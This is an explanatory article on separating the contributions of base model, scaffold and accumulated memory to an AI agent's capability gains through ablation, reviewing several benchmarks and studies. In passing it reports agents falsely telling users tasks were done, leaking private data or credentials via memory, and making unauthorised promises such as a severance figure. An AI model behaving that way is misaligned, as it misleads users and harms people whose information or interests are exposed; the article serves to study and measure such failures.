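# Tracing an AI agent's capability gains to its memory, scaffold or base model by ablation

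## What is being separated when an agent's gain is attributed?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, such as reading files, running commands or searching the web, and uses the results to choose its next action. Companies keep changing their agents after release, and an agent that solved 40% of a set of test tasks in February might solve 60% of them in May. Attributing that gain means finding out which change to the agent produced it. The usual method is ablation, in which the experimenter removes, empties or replaces one component, reruns the same test and compares the scores.

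### The parts of a deployed agent

The base model is the trained language model with its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training sets. It keeps nothing between calls, so whatever turns it into an agent has to come from outside. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes an agent as a pair, the model's parameters and a scaffold around them. The scaffold is software that developers build. It includes the standing instructions (the system prompt), the tools, the loop that calls the model again after each action, and the code that selects which text the model sees. Many 2026 papers call it the harness.

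An agent that has been at work for a while has a third part, its learned state, which is everything it has written and kept from earlier work. Some of this is a memory store of notes, facts and records of past work that the agent can retrieve later. The rest is a skill library of procedures saved as text or code for reuse on new tasks. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant that works on a large codebase for a week. Without stored notes, it rediscovers the directory layout every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

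Text that the model holds only while working on a single task does not count as learned state. Ren and colleagues also exclude it from their definition of the agent, since the system typically discards it when the task ends.

### Three months with a coding assistant

The memory, scaffold and base model of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, can all change within three months. A team might install it in February 2026, test it on a fixed set of programming tasks, and repeat the test in May.

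The base model changed. In February the assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and on April 16 Anthropic released Opus 4.7.

The scaffold changed several times, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes what went wrong. On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. On March 26 it shipped a feature to clear old reasoning from idle sessions, but a bug discarded that reasoning on every later turn. On April 16 it added a system prompt instruction that capped the length of the model's messages. Users reported that the assistant had got worse, but Anthropic found that its programming interface, through which other software calls the same models, was unaffected. By April 20 the company had undone or repaired all three changes, though the May scaffold still differed from the February one because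 the default effort for Opus 4.7 was now one level above high.

Meanwhile the learned state grew. Claude Code has an auto memory feature, on by default, with which the model saves build commands, debugging insights and the user's preferences as plain text files in one directory per project. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index file at the start of every session, and the model opens the other files when it needs them. The version number doesn't change when these files grow, so two teams that installed the same release on the same day can later have quite different assistants.

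A rise in the team's score could come from any of this. The new model and the new instruction both reached users on April 16, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. Anthropic's engineers later tested the instruction by removing lines from the system prompt and rerunning their evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which points to the prompt, since the older model was affected too. Weeks of internal testing before the release had shown no loss on a narrower set of evaluations, and an ablation can only find effects that its tasks can detect.

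### What developers build and what the agent writes

Much of the literature divides an agent into two parts rather than the three described above. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) adopts the formula Agent = Model + Harness, where the harness is all code, configuration and execution logic outside the model, including skills. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, counts persistent memory and reusable skills among the harness's components, and *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) includes memory that persists across sessions. Ren and colleagues likewise count memory as part of the scaffold, along with prompts, tools and control logic.

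That is a reasonable way to describe what surrounds a model, but for attribution it merges the scaffold with learned state, which change for different reasons and on different schedules. Du's notation separates them. Before each action, the agent reads from its memory M through a function R, and after the action a function U updates M. Developers supply R and U, so both belong to the scaffold. The agent's own work fills M, so M is learned state. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) makes a similar distinction by giving the harness responsibility for deciding where state is stored.

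*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports an experiment that illustrates the benefit of separating memory from harness. Agents performed simulated retail customer-service tasks, first on their own and then inside memory-control software with a starting package that held no learned content. With the model GPT-OSS-20B, the score rose from 45.35 to 50.58, a difference of 5.23 points with a 95% confidence interval from −1.16 to +11.63. Learned content then added 10.17 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Counting memory as part of the harness would give a harness gain of about 15 points, although the larger share came from what the agent had stored and only that part was distinguishable from zero. With three other models, neither difference was distinguishable from noise. The GPT-OSS-20B interval for the software without learned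 content is also wide enough to include a real effect of several points.

Some cases are hard to classify. Claude Code also reads instruction files written by the user rather than by Anthropic or the agent, and it is simplest to treat these as part of the scaffold and hold them constant. But the user can ask the agent to edit those files, and from then on they contain learned state. Skills are harder to classify, since a procedure written by an expert and one written by the agent can sit in the same folder in the same format. Ren and colleagues observe that an agent can store a skill as a prompt, a tool, a memory entry, control logic or even weights. Experimenters therefore can't classify an item by where it is stored, and who wrote it is a better test. That test works less well for agents that rewrite their own control code, so experimenters who study those agents have to state whether they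 count the edits as scaffold or as learned state.

### The score as a function of three arguments

With the parts fixed, the score of an agent is a function v(M, S, L), where M now stands for the base model, S for the scaffold and L for the learned state. Its value is the expected success rate on a fixed set of n tasks:

v(M, S, L) = (1/n) × [p₁(M, S, L) + … + pₙ(M, S, L)]

Here pᵢ is the probability that this configuration solves task i. The same agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so experimenters estimate v from repeated attempts. The task set, grading, and budget of time and tokens stay the same throughout. If they change, the scores no longer measure the same function.

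A gain is the difference v(M₁, S₁, L₁) − v(M₀, S₀, L₀), where 0 marks the first assessment and 1 the second. Attributing the gain means identifying which component produced it: the memory M, the scaffold S or the base model L. With an old and a new version of each component, there are eight possible configurations, and a before-and-after comparison measures two of them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the team measured the initial 40% on the day of installation, when L₀ was empty. In May it empties the memory and reruns the test, and the score falls from 60% to 52%. Learned state therefore accounts for 8 points, given the new model and scaffold. The team then restores the old scaffold, with the memory still empty, and the score falls to 49%, which gives the scaffold 3 points and leaves 9 for the model. The shares must add up to the 20-point rise, but they might have been different if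 the team had restored the old model first, because some components work only in combination. Such an interaction complicates any division of credit.

Mixed configurations also occur in practice. After a scaffold release, the agent normally keeps the notes it wrote under the old scaffold, which is v(M₀, S₁, L₀). *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) tests a version of this situation, in which an agent's tools change while its experience carries over. Agents with structured memory passed 38.6% of tasks, compared with 33.0% for agents with raw records of past runs and 30.2% for agents without memory. Storing more text did not always help. Adding explicit tool descriptions to another memory method cut its pass rate from 36.9% to 30.3%.

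### One change at a time

The basic rule of ablation is to change only one thing between the two runs. If two arguments of v differ, the difference in score reflects their combined effect, and the experiment cannot separate their contributions.

Much published evidence changes more than one component at a time. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that most comparisons pair each model with its own vendor's harness, so a gap between two rows of a results table may come from the model, the harness or both. The benchmark, which has a published design but no results yet, is designed to run every model under every harness. It compares harnesses only at a fixed model and models only at a fixed harness. It also requires every harness to offer the same tools for a given task. Otherwise a harness with more tools would appear to gain less from added skills simply because it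 needed them less.

If the agent is allowed to save notes to memory during the test, its second attempt at a task can draw on the first, so the attempts are no longer independent. Dong and colleagues therefore start each memory-off run in a new session with a new workspace and memory area, and let nothing a run produces reach a later one.

Even removing memory can change both L and S. Turning off auto memory in Claude Code takes away the notes and also disables the machinery that writes and loads them. Deleting the files leaves that machinery in place, but the agent can then write new notes during the test unless the experimenter resets the directory before each task.

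*GenMem* (2026), which presents a memory system that keeps refining its stored experience, contains a set of ablations that shows how much the choice of removal matters. Each variant ran on 200 samples for three rounds of learning:

| Variant | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 49.5 |
| Memory bank frozen, still readable | 46.5 |
| No memory access | 41.0 |
| Memory kept, retrieval by embedding similarity | 37.0 |

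The agent scores 8.5 points higher than it does with no memory, which measures the value of memory. It scores 3.0 points higher than it does with the frozen bank, which measures the value of continued refinement, though that difference is small for 200 samples. Both are correct ablations of "memory". In the last row, the agent still had a memory and kept refining it, but scored 4 points below an agent with none. The 8.5-point gain therefore applies to this memory read through this retriever, which is part of the scaffold.

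Mistaking a comparison of whole systems for an ablation produces errors that spread through the literature. Du's survey states that Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft and saves working routines as code in a skill library, progressed 15.3 times more slowly without that library. But a table in the same survey gives 15.3 as Voyager's advantage over earlier Minecraft agents. If the table is right, the figure compares different systems and cannot be credited to the library.

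### Four families of design

Experiments that try to separate the three arguments fall into four families.

- To wipe or empty, the experimenter runs the same model and scaffold with the learned state and then again as a fresh instance, which has none.
- To freeze and transfer, the experimenter takes a snapshot of the learned state, tests it read-only so that the test does not alter it, and often hands it to a different model.
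- To swap, the experimenter replaces the base model or the scaffold and keeps everything else.
- To replay, the experimenter takes the record of an earlier run, changes one part of it and lets the agent carry on from that point.

Wiping, transferring and swapping all estimate differences in v, which is an average over tasks and attempts. Replay starts from one particular run, so it estimates what would have happened in that run.

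### The 2023 work on post-training enhancements

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, December 2023) was an earlier attempt to measure what the software around a model contributes, written when GPT-4 was a current model. It reviews techniques that improve a model after its initial training and sorts them into five types: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several candidate solutions, and better data for further training. Because the techniques improved scores on different benchmarks, the paper converts each improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with computing power C reaches some score with the enhancement, and an unenhanced model would need C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C.

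One case Davidson and colleagues studied was Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained further to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much computing power to train, so they judged the gain from the further training equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. The further training itself used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. Most of the techniques they surveyed gave gains equivalent to more than a fivefold increase.

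They ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Their approach was also hard to apply to agents. A bare language model cannot browse the web or execute code, so many agent tasks have no unenhanced model to compare with, however large. They suggested comparing different agent architectures instead, but noted that little data existed for this. Their categories also did not match the components of an agent. "Post-training enhancement" covered both additional training, which changes the weights, and prompts and scaffolds, which do not. Their entry for agents combined delegation to copies of the model with reading and writing memory. They suspected that combining enhancements gives diminishing returns, but found too few studies reporting both separate and joint results to check this.

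### Why the question matters for capability assessment

Developers and outside evaluators test AI systems for dangerous capabilities before release, and each result describes a single configuration. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of 164 scholarly works and 146 other records, finds that developers commonly evaluate coding agents as models but deploy them as systems, and that improvements measured in one layer often fail to show up in the final outcome. For safety testing, Davidson and colleagues (2023) recommended using the best enhancements available, treating the result as a lower bound, and triggering protective measures at a capability level below the one that causes concern. Learned state makes assessment harder because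 it accumulates afterward without any decision by the developer. A test of the February assistant with an empty memory directory measured v(M₀, S₀, ∅), but by May the team was using the configuration (M₁, S₁, L₁). How far the first result still holds, and what to reassess, depend on which of these three changes moved the score.

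## What does comparing an experienced agent with a fresh copy measure?

Learned state is the easiest of the three components to ablate, because an experimenter can usually run today's agent without its notes but cannot always get last month's model or scaffold.

### Running the comparison

The comparison has five steps.

1. The agent works through a set of learning tasks with its memory switched on, and writes its own notes and skills.
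2. The experimenter copies the resulting learned state and freezes the copy.
3. The experimenter resets everything else that the learning tasks changed, such as files and accounts.
4. The agent attempts the test tasks in new sessions, once with access to the frozen copy and once without. The model, scaffold, prompts, tools, time limits and grader stay the same.
5. The experimenter subtracts the score without access from the score with it.

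The agent should write the notes itself because agents imitate whatever history they receive. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose tools changed after the agents had learned to use them. When the researchers wrote the agent's history by hand and included one checking step, the agents copied that step, which removed most of the harm from the tool change.

The reset matters because an agent can carry over more than its notes. *MC-EvoBench* (2026), a Minecraft benchmark, counts inventory, tools, position and terrain changes as part of the world, and memories, prompts and model updates as part of the agent. Every test starts from the same registered world, so a pickaxe made during the learning phase cannot raise the score.

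With M for the base model, S for the scaffold, L for the learned state and ∅ for an empty one, the result is

Δ = v(M, S, L) − v(M, S, ∅)

Δ measures how much the learned state helps this model, with this scaffold, on these tasks, at the time of the snapshot. Repeating the test with later snapshots would show whether that benefit grows. Δ does not measure how much the agent has improved since installation or how much the same notes would help a different model. *REM* (2026), a study of memory for coding agents, ran five models once each and found that memory helped those in a middle range of ability and lowered the results of the strongest. A company that installs a better model could therefore see Δ shrink or turn negative even if the notes stay the same.

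### PAST-Bench

*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to personal agents, which keep a user's preferences, past tasks and working procedures from one session to the next. The benchmark has 26 scenarios, called task families, and 204 episodes. Each episode is one task in a new session, and the context is cleared between episodes, so an agent can carry information forward only through its saved state.

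The families cover four capabilities:

- Memory (5 families, 41 episodes) requires the agent to recall and apply a fact or preference.
- Procedural reuse (8 families, 64 episodes) requires it to repeat a technical workflow with several steps.
- Information gathering (6 families, 48 episodes) tests whether it looks something up at the right moment. The experimenters place the record in its store beforehand.
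- Update (7 families, 51 episodes) requires it to replace an old fact or rule with a corrected one.

In one memory family, an early episode sets the rule that outside observers may appear in meeting summaries but must not receive the source note. In a later episode, the agent has to share a planning note "with the people who should receive it" and is not reminded of the rule. In a recorded failure, the agent sent the note to all four participants, including the observer.

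Episodes within a family have different roles. Cold episodes show how the agent behaves before it could have saved anything. Learning episodes give it something to save, and evaluation episodes test whether it uses what it saved. Control episodes test other explanations for a gain. No-retention controls remove the earlier state, distractors add irrelevant or superficially similar information, stale controls present obsolete memories, and wrong-mechanism controls offer the wrong skill or source of evidence. Xue and colleagues accept a family's gap as evidence of learning only if it exceeds what the control episodes could explain.

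Each evaluation episode runs with and without access to the state that earlier episodes in its family produced, while the prompt, grader, tools and random seed stay the same. A grader scores the result from 0 to 1, with 80% of the weight on completing the task and 20% on recovering from tool errors. A safety violation sets the score to zero. The overall gap averages episodes within families, then families within capabilities, then the four capabilities, so the five memory families count as much as the eight procedural ones.

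The table gives results for seven base models, all running in Hermes, an open-source agent framework that serves as the scaffold. The last column separately measures whether the agent saved and retrieved information as intended.

| Base model | Score without access | Score with access | Memory gap | Procedural gap | Information gap | Update gap | Overall gap | Path evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
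| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.75 | +0.37 | +0.19 | +0.07 | +0.34 | +0.24 | 0.80 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.52 | 0.71 | +0.23 | +0.09 | +0.11 | +0.36 | +0.20 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.71 | +0.32 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.29 | +0.20 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.67 | +0.26 | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.28 | +0.19 | 0.70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.57 | 0.73 | +0.33 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.17 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.50 | 0.67 | +0.33 | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.18 | +0.17 | 0.71 |
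| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.53 | 0.66 | +0.26 | +0.05 | +0.09 | +0.12 | +0.13 | 0.64 |

All seven models did better with access to their saved state, and most of the gain came from the memory and update families. This is partly because an agent that cannot see the earlier rule cannot recover it, so it loses points however capable it is. The scores without access all fall between 0.49 and 0.57. The gap therefore measures how well an agent uses saved information on tasks that require it. The same agent would probably gain less in ordinary work, where many tasks need no memory.

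A gap also doesn't measure an agent's starting level. Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 both gained 0.26 on the memory families, but Opus rose from 0.32 to 0.58 and MiniMax from 0.50 to 0.77. Opus with its memories scored only slightly higher than MiniMax without them.

The results have some weaknesses. Xue and colleagues describe the scores as averages over three runs, but an appendix lists only two configurations with three independent runs, both using MiniMax-M2.7, and gives the spread only for those two. In the Hermes configuration, the overall gap was 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and six of the 26 families had negative gaps, the worst being −0.23. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also generated the tasks and graders and then took the test themselves, although Opus shows no sign of having benefited.

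### Whether the gain took the intended path

A positive gap does not prove that the agent learned as its designers intended. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can store information and never retrieve it, or retrieve it and use it badly. Xue and colleagues therefore also specify, for each episode, what the agent should have saved and where it should have looked, and compare this with its saved files and logged actions.

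The resulting path score, which they call mechanism evidence, is the average of five parts:

- whether the agent saved the right content while learning;
- whether it gave correct answers after retrieving from the expected place;
- whether it updated old entries and answered correctly afterward;
- how well its score held up on evaluation tasks further removed from the original one;
- how little irrelevant material it saved.

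The path score is useful when two agents have the same gap. With MiniMax-M2.7 as the base model, Hermes and nanobot, another personal-agent framework, both gained 0.13 from access to saved state, but Hermes had a path score of 0.64 and nanobot 0.57. Their gains were also spread differently across the four capabilities. Hermes improved on all of them, most on memory (+0.26). Nanobot gained 0.37 on update tasks and only 0.06 on memory, and it lost 0.06 on procedures. Xue and colleagues found no consistent pattern in nanobot's records of saving something and later reading it back.

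The 0.07 difference in path scores is weaker evidence than the breakdown by capability, because the paper reports no run-to-run spread for the path score. Three of the path score's five parts also depend on how well the agent answered, so an agent that solves more tasks for any reason will tend to get a higher path score too. The paper tested other ways of calculating the score on archived Hermes records, and most rankings stayed the same. Removing the credit for expected keywords changed the results most, with a rank correlation of 0.87 against the original.

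Xue and colleagues call the on/off design "a strong design control rather than a causal proof". They say the path score doesn't prove cause either, because it shows only that the records are consistent with the expected path. A stronger test would be to delete or corrupt a particular saved item and check whether the agent's behaviour changes, but they leave this to future work.

### Hermes+ and the trouble with larger gaps

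After inspecting the failures, Xue and colleagues built Hermes+, which adds five mechanisms to the scaffold. One makes the agent consult saved state before it plans. Another stores memories as structured records and shows only the current value. A third saves procedures as ranked skills that the agent can revise. A fourth, the retrieval gate, blocks an answer that depends on earlier information until the agent has looked that information up. The fifth overwrites outdated entries at the end of a session.

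They report that Hermes+ raised the overall gap with MiniMax-M2.7 from 0.13 to 0.15 and the path score from 0.64 to 0.73. The underlying scores are less encouraging. In the table below, the score without access is the score with access minus the gap.

| Scaffold | Score with access | Score without access | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 0.66 | 0.53 | +0.13 |
| Hermes with the retrieval gate only | 0.55 | 0.38 | +0.17 |
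| Hermes+ with all five mechanisms | 0.66 | 0.51 | +0.15 |

Hermes+ scored no higher than Hermes when both had access to saved state. The gap between its scores with and without access was larger because it did slightly worse without access. The variant with only the retrieval gate had the largest overall gap. With memory on, it scored 0.11 lower than plain Hermes. A developer who selected scaffolds by the size of the gap would have picked a worse assistant, so both scores need to be reported alongside the gap.

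The increase of 0.02 is also smaller than the variation between runs, as Xue and colleagues acknowledge. The standard deviations were 0.04 for Hermes and 0.06 for Hermes+. The clearest improvement was on update tasks, where the score with access rose from 0.62 to 0.74 and the gap from 0.12 to 0.24. None of the five mechanisms alone raised the update gap above 0.16, so they seem to have worked better together on these tasks. On procedures, the score with access fell from 0.55 to 0.38. In a focused follow-up, removing the structured memory raised the procedural gap from 0.085 to 0.108, which suggests that this memory was partly responsible. But the full Hermes+ had a procedural gap of 0.085 in the follow-up and −0.02 in the main benchmark, so it is hard to draw conclusions from the procedural results.

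With the four other models tested, the gap rose by 0.02 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, stayed the same for GPT-5.4, and fell slightly for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. With MiniMax-M2.7, Hermes+ used about two and a half times as many tokens per episode as Hermes.

### Held-out tasks: altk-evolve on AppWorld

The evaluation episodes in PAST-Bench depend on what the agent learned from the same family. Whether experience helps on tasks the agent has never met is a separate question, and some on/off comparisons can't answer it. For instance, *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) compared a computer-use agent that had a skill library with one whose library stayed empty, but each round repeated the same desktop tasks in the same order, so a gain could come partly from skills that fit only those tasks.

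*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) tests altk-evolve, an open-source IBM library that turns records of an agent's past runs into short written guidelines. The benchmark, AppWorld, simulates everyday applications such as email, payments and music, and the agent completes tasks by writing code. The library drew its guidelines from the training and development tasks, and the agent then attempted 168 separate test tasks with and without the guidelines. It used GPT-4.1 and the same control loop in both conditions.

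With the guidelines, the agent completed 73.2% of tasks, compared with 69.6% without them, a difference of six tasks. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, each containing several variants of one task, and the agent completes a scenario only if it solves every variant. The share of scenarios completed rose from 50.0% to 64.3%. Among the hardest scenarios it rose from 19.1% to 47.6%, but there are only 21 of these, so the increase was from 4 scenarios to 10.

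A difference of six tasks is close to the noise. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, a second paper on the same library, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) found that about 32 of the 168 tasks changed outcome between identical runs of one model, even with a fixed seed and a temperature of zero, although the total hardly changed. They treat any difference below about five tasks as noise. When they tested GPT-4.1 in CUGA, IBM's multi-agent assistant, the average gain in task completion over three trials was only 1.39 points, or about two tasks, and they say this does not establish the size of the effect.

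Some other models gained more. On the benchmark's standard agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 79.8% to 89.3% with all its guidelines, and gpt-oss-120b rose from 39.9% to 51.2%. GPT-5.5 rose from 92.3% to 95.2%, Gemma-4-31B gained 1.2 points, and GLM-5 scored 87.5% with or without guidelines. Each model had written its own guidelines, so the differences reflect both how well a model writes guidelines and how well it follows them. gpt-oss-120b did better still, at 55.4%, with about 29 selected guidelines instead of all 199. But the researchers had already used the development tasks for learning, so they had to compare configurations on the test tasks, which probably inflates the best configuration's score.

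The gap is also a net figure, because some guidelines did harm. One told the agent to keep requesting pages of results until a page held fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the application's default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task it had solved without guidelines. Many separate runs had produced that guideline, so Jayaram and colleagues conclude that repetition is poor evidence that a lesson is correct.

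A comparison can also find no effect because the agent never saved any new memories. An early 50-task evaluation of memory in CUGA found no significant effect, but the researchers later discovered that a software fault had stopped the agent from writing new memories, so its store still held only its initial contents. The on/off comparison had worked as designed, but there was almost nothing to switch off. A check of saved records, like the one in PAST-Bench, would have immediately shown that no memories were being added.

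Subtracting each agent's baseline is still much better than comparing final scores. With DeepSeek-V3.2, altk-evolve reached 89.3% and a rival memory method, Agentic Context Engineering, reached 80.4%. But the two methods ran on different agents, which scored 79.8% and 72.0% without memory. The gains were 9.5 and 8.4 points, so most of altk-evolve's apparent advantage came from the scaffold.

### Three possible baselines

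The "without memory" baseline can be the agent as it was on its first day, a fresh copy of today's agent, or today's agent with access to its memory blocked. The first two are the same unless the model or scaffold has changed since installation.

Take the invented coding team again, whose assistant rose from 40% in February to 60% in May.

| Baseline | Model and scaffold | Baseline score | Apparent gain from a current score of 60% |
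|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on its first day | February | 40% | 20 points |
| Fresh copy today | May | 52% | 8 points |
| Today's agent, memory blocked | May | 50% | 10 points |

The first-day baseline credits experience with everything that happened in three months, including the 12 points that came from the new model and scaffold. Its gain is the fresh-copy gain plus the effect of those updates:

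v(M₁, S₁, L₁) − v(M₀, S₀, ∅) = [v(M₁, S₁, L₁) − v(M₁, S₁, ∅)] + [v(M₁, S₁, ∅) − v(M₀, S₀, ∅)]

The choice of baseline can even change whether the agent appears to have learned anything. Suppose instead that a bad scaffold release had cut the fresh copy's score to 33%, and that adding the notes raised it to 41%. The assistant would then score 1 point higher than it did on its first day, three months earlier, but 8 points higher than a fresh copy without its notes.

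An agent's notes can also make it perform worse. Xu and colleagues built small calendar, task-list and mail services and silently changed one detail of how each worked, for example by reversing the meaning of a priority number. When the documentation did not explain the detail, agents without experience succeeded in 63% of the final tasks, agents whose experience matched the current version in 100%, and agents whose experience came from the other version in 23%. Experience therefore raised the success rate by 37 percentage points before a change and lowered it by 40 after one. With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88–100% of tasks and agents with outdated experience in 26–49%. In 347 of the 348 failures with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done. Comparing the agent with a fresh copy after the change reveals the problem, which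 the agent's own reports would not have done.

Blocking access to memory is the most convenient baseline because the experimenter need not delete anything, and PAST-Bench uses it. How close it comes to a fresh copy depends on what the block leaves behind. In the invented example, the blocked agent scores 2 points lower than the fresh copy because its instructions still tell it to consult its notes and it wastes steps on failed reads. This makes the gap too large. If the agent has edited an instruction file that the block doesn't cover, it keeps some of its experience and the gap comes out too small. Removing the memory software, as in the altk-evolve baseline, avoids failed reads but also removes the software's own contribution, which only a further run with an empty store can separate.

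The first-day score is also a weak baseline because it comes from a different occasion. *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026) includes a control agent that stored nothing and never changed. On the same 40 held-out tasks, it scored 27.5% in one round and 45% in the next, a difference of seven tasks. Someone who switched on a memory feature between those rounds would have seen a 17.5-point improvement that the feature did not cause. Xue and colleagues likewise use their cold episodes only to judge how much room for improvement a family offers, and use the matched run without access as the baseline.

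## How does memory's contribution change as the agent keeps working?

A single on/off comparison measures memory's contribution at one moment, but the agent keeps adding notes afterward. Recording the agent's results month by month does not isolate the change in memory's contribution, because the incoming tasks change too.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) show the problem in *Remembering More, Risking More*, using the mailbox of one employee of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They ran an email agent through the mailbox's 1,867 messages, dated January 2000 to August 2001, and counted its unsafe replies, such as those that leaked private information or made promises the agent had no authority to make. The count rose both with and without memory. As Enron approached collapse, the volume of email grew and the subjects became more sensitive, so both agents had more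 chances to reply unsafely. The agent with memory gave more unsafe replies, but the chart cannot show whether memory became more harmful because the store had grown or because the mail had become riskier.

A stream of tasks whose mix changes over time is non-stationary. Suppose that the model and scaffold stay the same, that tasks T₁ arrive in the first month and T₂ in the second, and that the learned state grows from L₁ to L₂. With v(T, L) for the score on tasks T with learned state L, the change in score is

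v(T₂, L₂) − v(T₁, L₁) = [v(T₂, L₂) − v(T₂, L₁)] + [v(T₂, L₁) − v(T₁, L₁)]

The first bracket is the effect of the additional memories, and the second is the effect of the change in tasks. A month-by-month chart shows only their sum. If the tasks stay fixed, the second bracket is zero.

### The trigger-probe protocol

Al-Tawaha and colleagues hold the tasks fixed with what they call a trigger-probe protocol, which uses the same probes at every stage. Each probe is an ordinary request, such as a student asking whether a course counts toward graduation.

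1. The experimenter empties the memory and replays the first n interactions of the stream, so that the agent builds the store it would have had at that point.
2. The experimenter freezes the store.
3. The agent answers the 40 probes with access to the frozen store.
4. The same model answers the same probes again without memory.
5. The experimenter repeats all of this with n larger by 200.

An answer counts as a memory-induced violation only if it meets three conditions. An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, must rate the answer with memory as unsafe, the paired answer without memory must be safe, and the unsafe content must match something the agent retrieved from its store. The violation rate at n is the share of probes that meet all three.

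One of their examples shows how such a violation arises without an attacker. An agent had processed two authorised emails, offering one employee £15,000 in severance and another £25,000. Its memory software condensed the emails into a severance range for European staff, and when a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000.

Besides the Enron mail, the researchers used two synthetic streams of about 4,000 messages each, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar. They tested eight memory designs. The simplest returns everything it has stored, another keeps only the most recent items, and a third searches its whole history for text similar to the request. The other five (Generative Agents, MemoryBank, Self-Controlled Memory, MemGPT and MemTree) combine similarity search with summaries or a preference for recent items.

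The violation rate usually rose with n, but the speed of the rise depended on the design. On the synthetic streams, similarity search, MemTree, Self-Controlled Memory and Generative Agents reached violation rates of about 30–50% of probes, while the design that kept only recent items stayed flat, often at 10–20%. Rates on the Enron mail were lower, around 5–15%, but the designs ranked in the same order.

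Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested whether message order mattered by shuffling the messages in blocks of 50 and then one by one, keeping n and the probes the same. The rise persisted under both shuffles, although MemTree's rate dropped substantially under the full shuffle. They conclude that accumulated content matters more than its order. However, they shuffled messages within each prefix of the stream, so a longer prefix of the Enron mail still contained more of the sensitive late messages. The registrar stream is better evidence that quantity matters, because its designers aimed to spread the opportunities for error evenly over time.

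They attribute the differences between designs to how widely each one searches and how often it returns summaries instead of original text. Search breadth fits the results well, but the use of summaries fits less well, because the plain similarity search returns no summaries and Generative Agents returns few, yet both had steep increases.

### Limits of the violation rate

The rates of 30–50% are higher than a user should expect in ordinary work. They come from a set of harmless requests that had each produced a violation with at least one memory design in a pilot run. The researchers describe this set as a stress test that enlarges the effect, and they report the same upward trend at lower rates on a randomly sampled set. The selection could also affect the slope. If the pilot ran with a large store, it would have favoured probes that pass early and fail late. The sample is also small, since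 with 40 probes a rate of 5–15% means two to six probes.

Each label also rests on one answer with memory and one without. Suppose memory has no effect and the model answers a probe unsafely 20% of the time. Its answer would then be unsafe with memory and safe without it in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of pairs. The third condition removes some of these pairs, but not those in which the unsafe answer happens to resemble retrieved text. The opposite result, safe with memory and unsafe without it, would also occur in 16% of pairs. The violation rate doesn't subtract these, so it counts violations that memory adds but not those it prevents.

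A human annotator checked 855 pairs of answers and judged 83 of the answers without memory to be unsafe, compared with 177 of the answers with memory. Memory thus roughly doubled the number of violations in these pairs, and the increase of 11 percentage points is a rough estimate of its net effect.

The same check shows that the automated judge overcounts memory-induced violations. It agreed with the human on about 91% of the memory-induced labels, but mainly because most pairs contained no such violation. The human confirmed only 81 of the 161 pairs that the judge labelled memory-induced, though the judge missed none. On the registrar stream, the human confirmed 29% of these labels, so a measured rate of 40% there could mean a true rate of about 12%.

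Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise the whole curve equally and so cannot create a trend. That is plausible for most of them, but in 26 of the 159 disagreements the judge mistook a person's own record for somebody else's, and a fuller store holds more records to confuse. Comparing the judge's accuracy at small and large n would settle whether the errors contribute to the trend. It is also unclear whether every label rests on a pair, because the main text requires the answer without memory, while an appendix describes it as an optional check.

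A second experiment does not use the judge. The researchers gave agents on OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms for agents that work inside a user's own computer, unique fake credentials and checked whether these appeared in anything the agents wrote. Each of the 20 probes led the agent to a note in its memory that described an unsafe procedure. The note stayed the same while the routine developer history around it grew from nothing to 20,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Violations rose in all seven tested combinations of model and platform. Since the note never changed, the increase must come from the surrounding history.

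The platform also mattered. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10% (two probes) on OpenClaw but reached 30% (six probes) on SecLaw. The researchers suggest that a longer memory draws attention away from safety instructions, and that routine talk of configuration files makes credentials seem ordinary. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

### When more experience lowers the score

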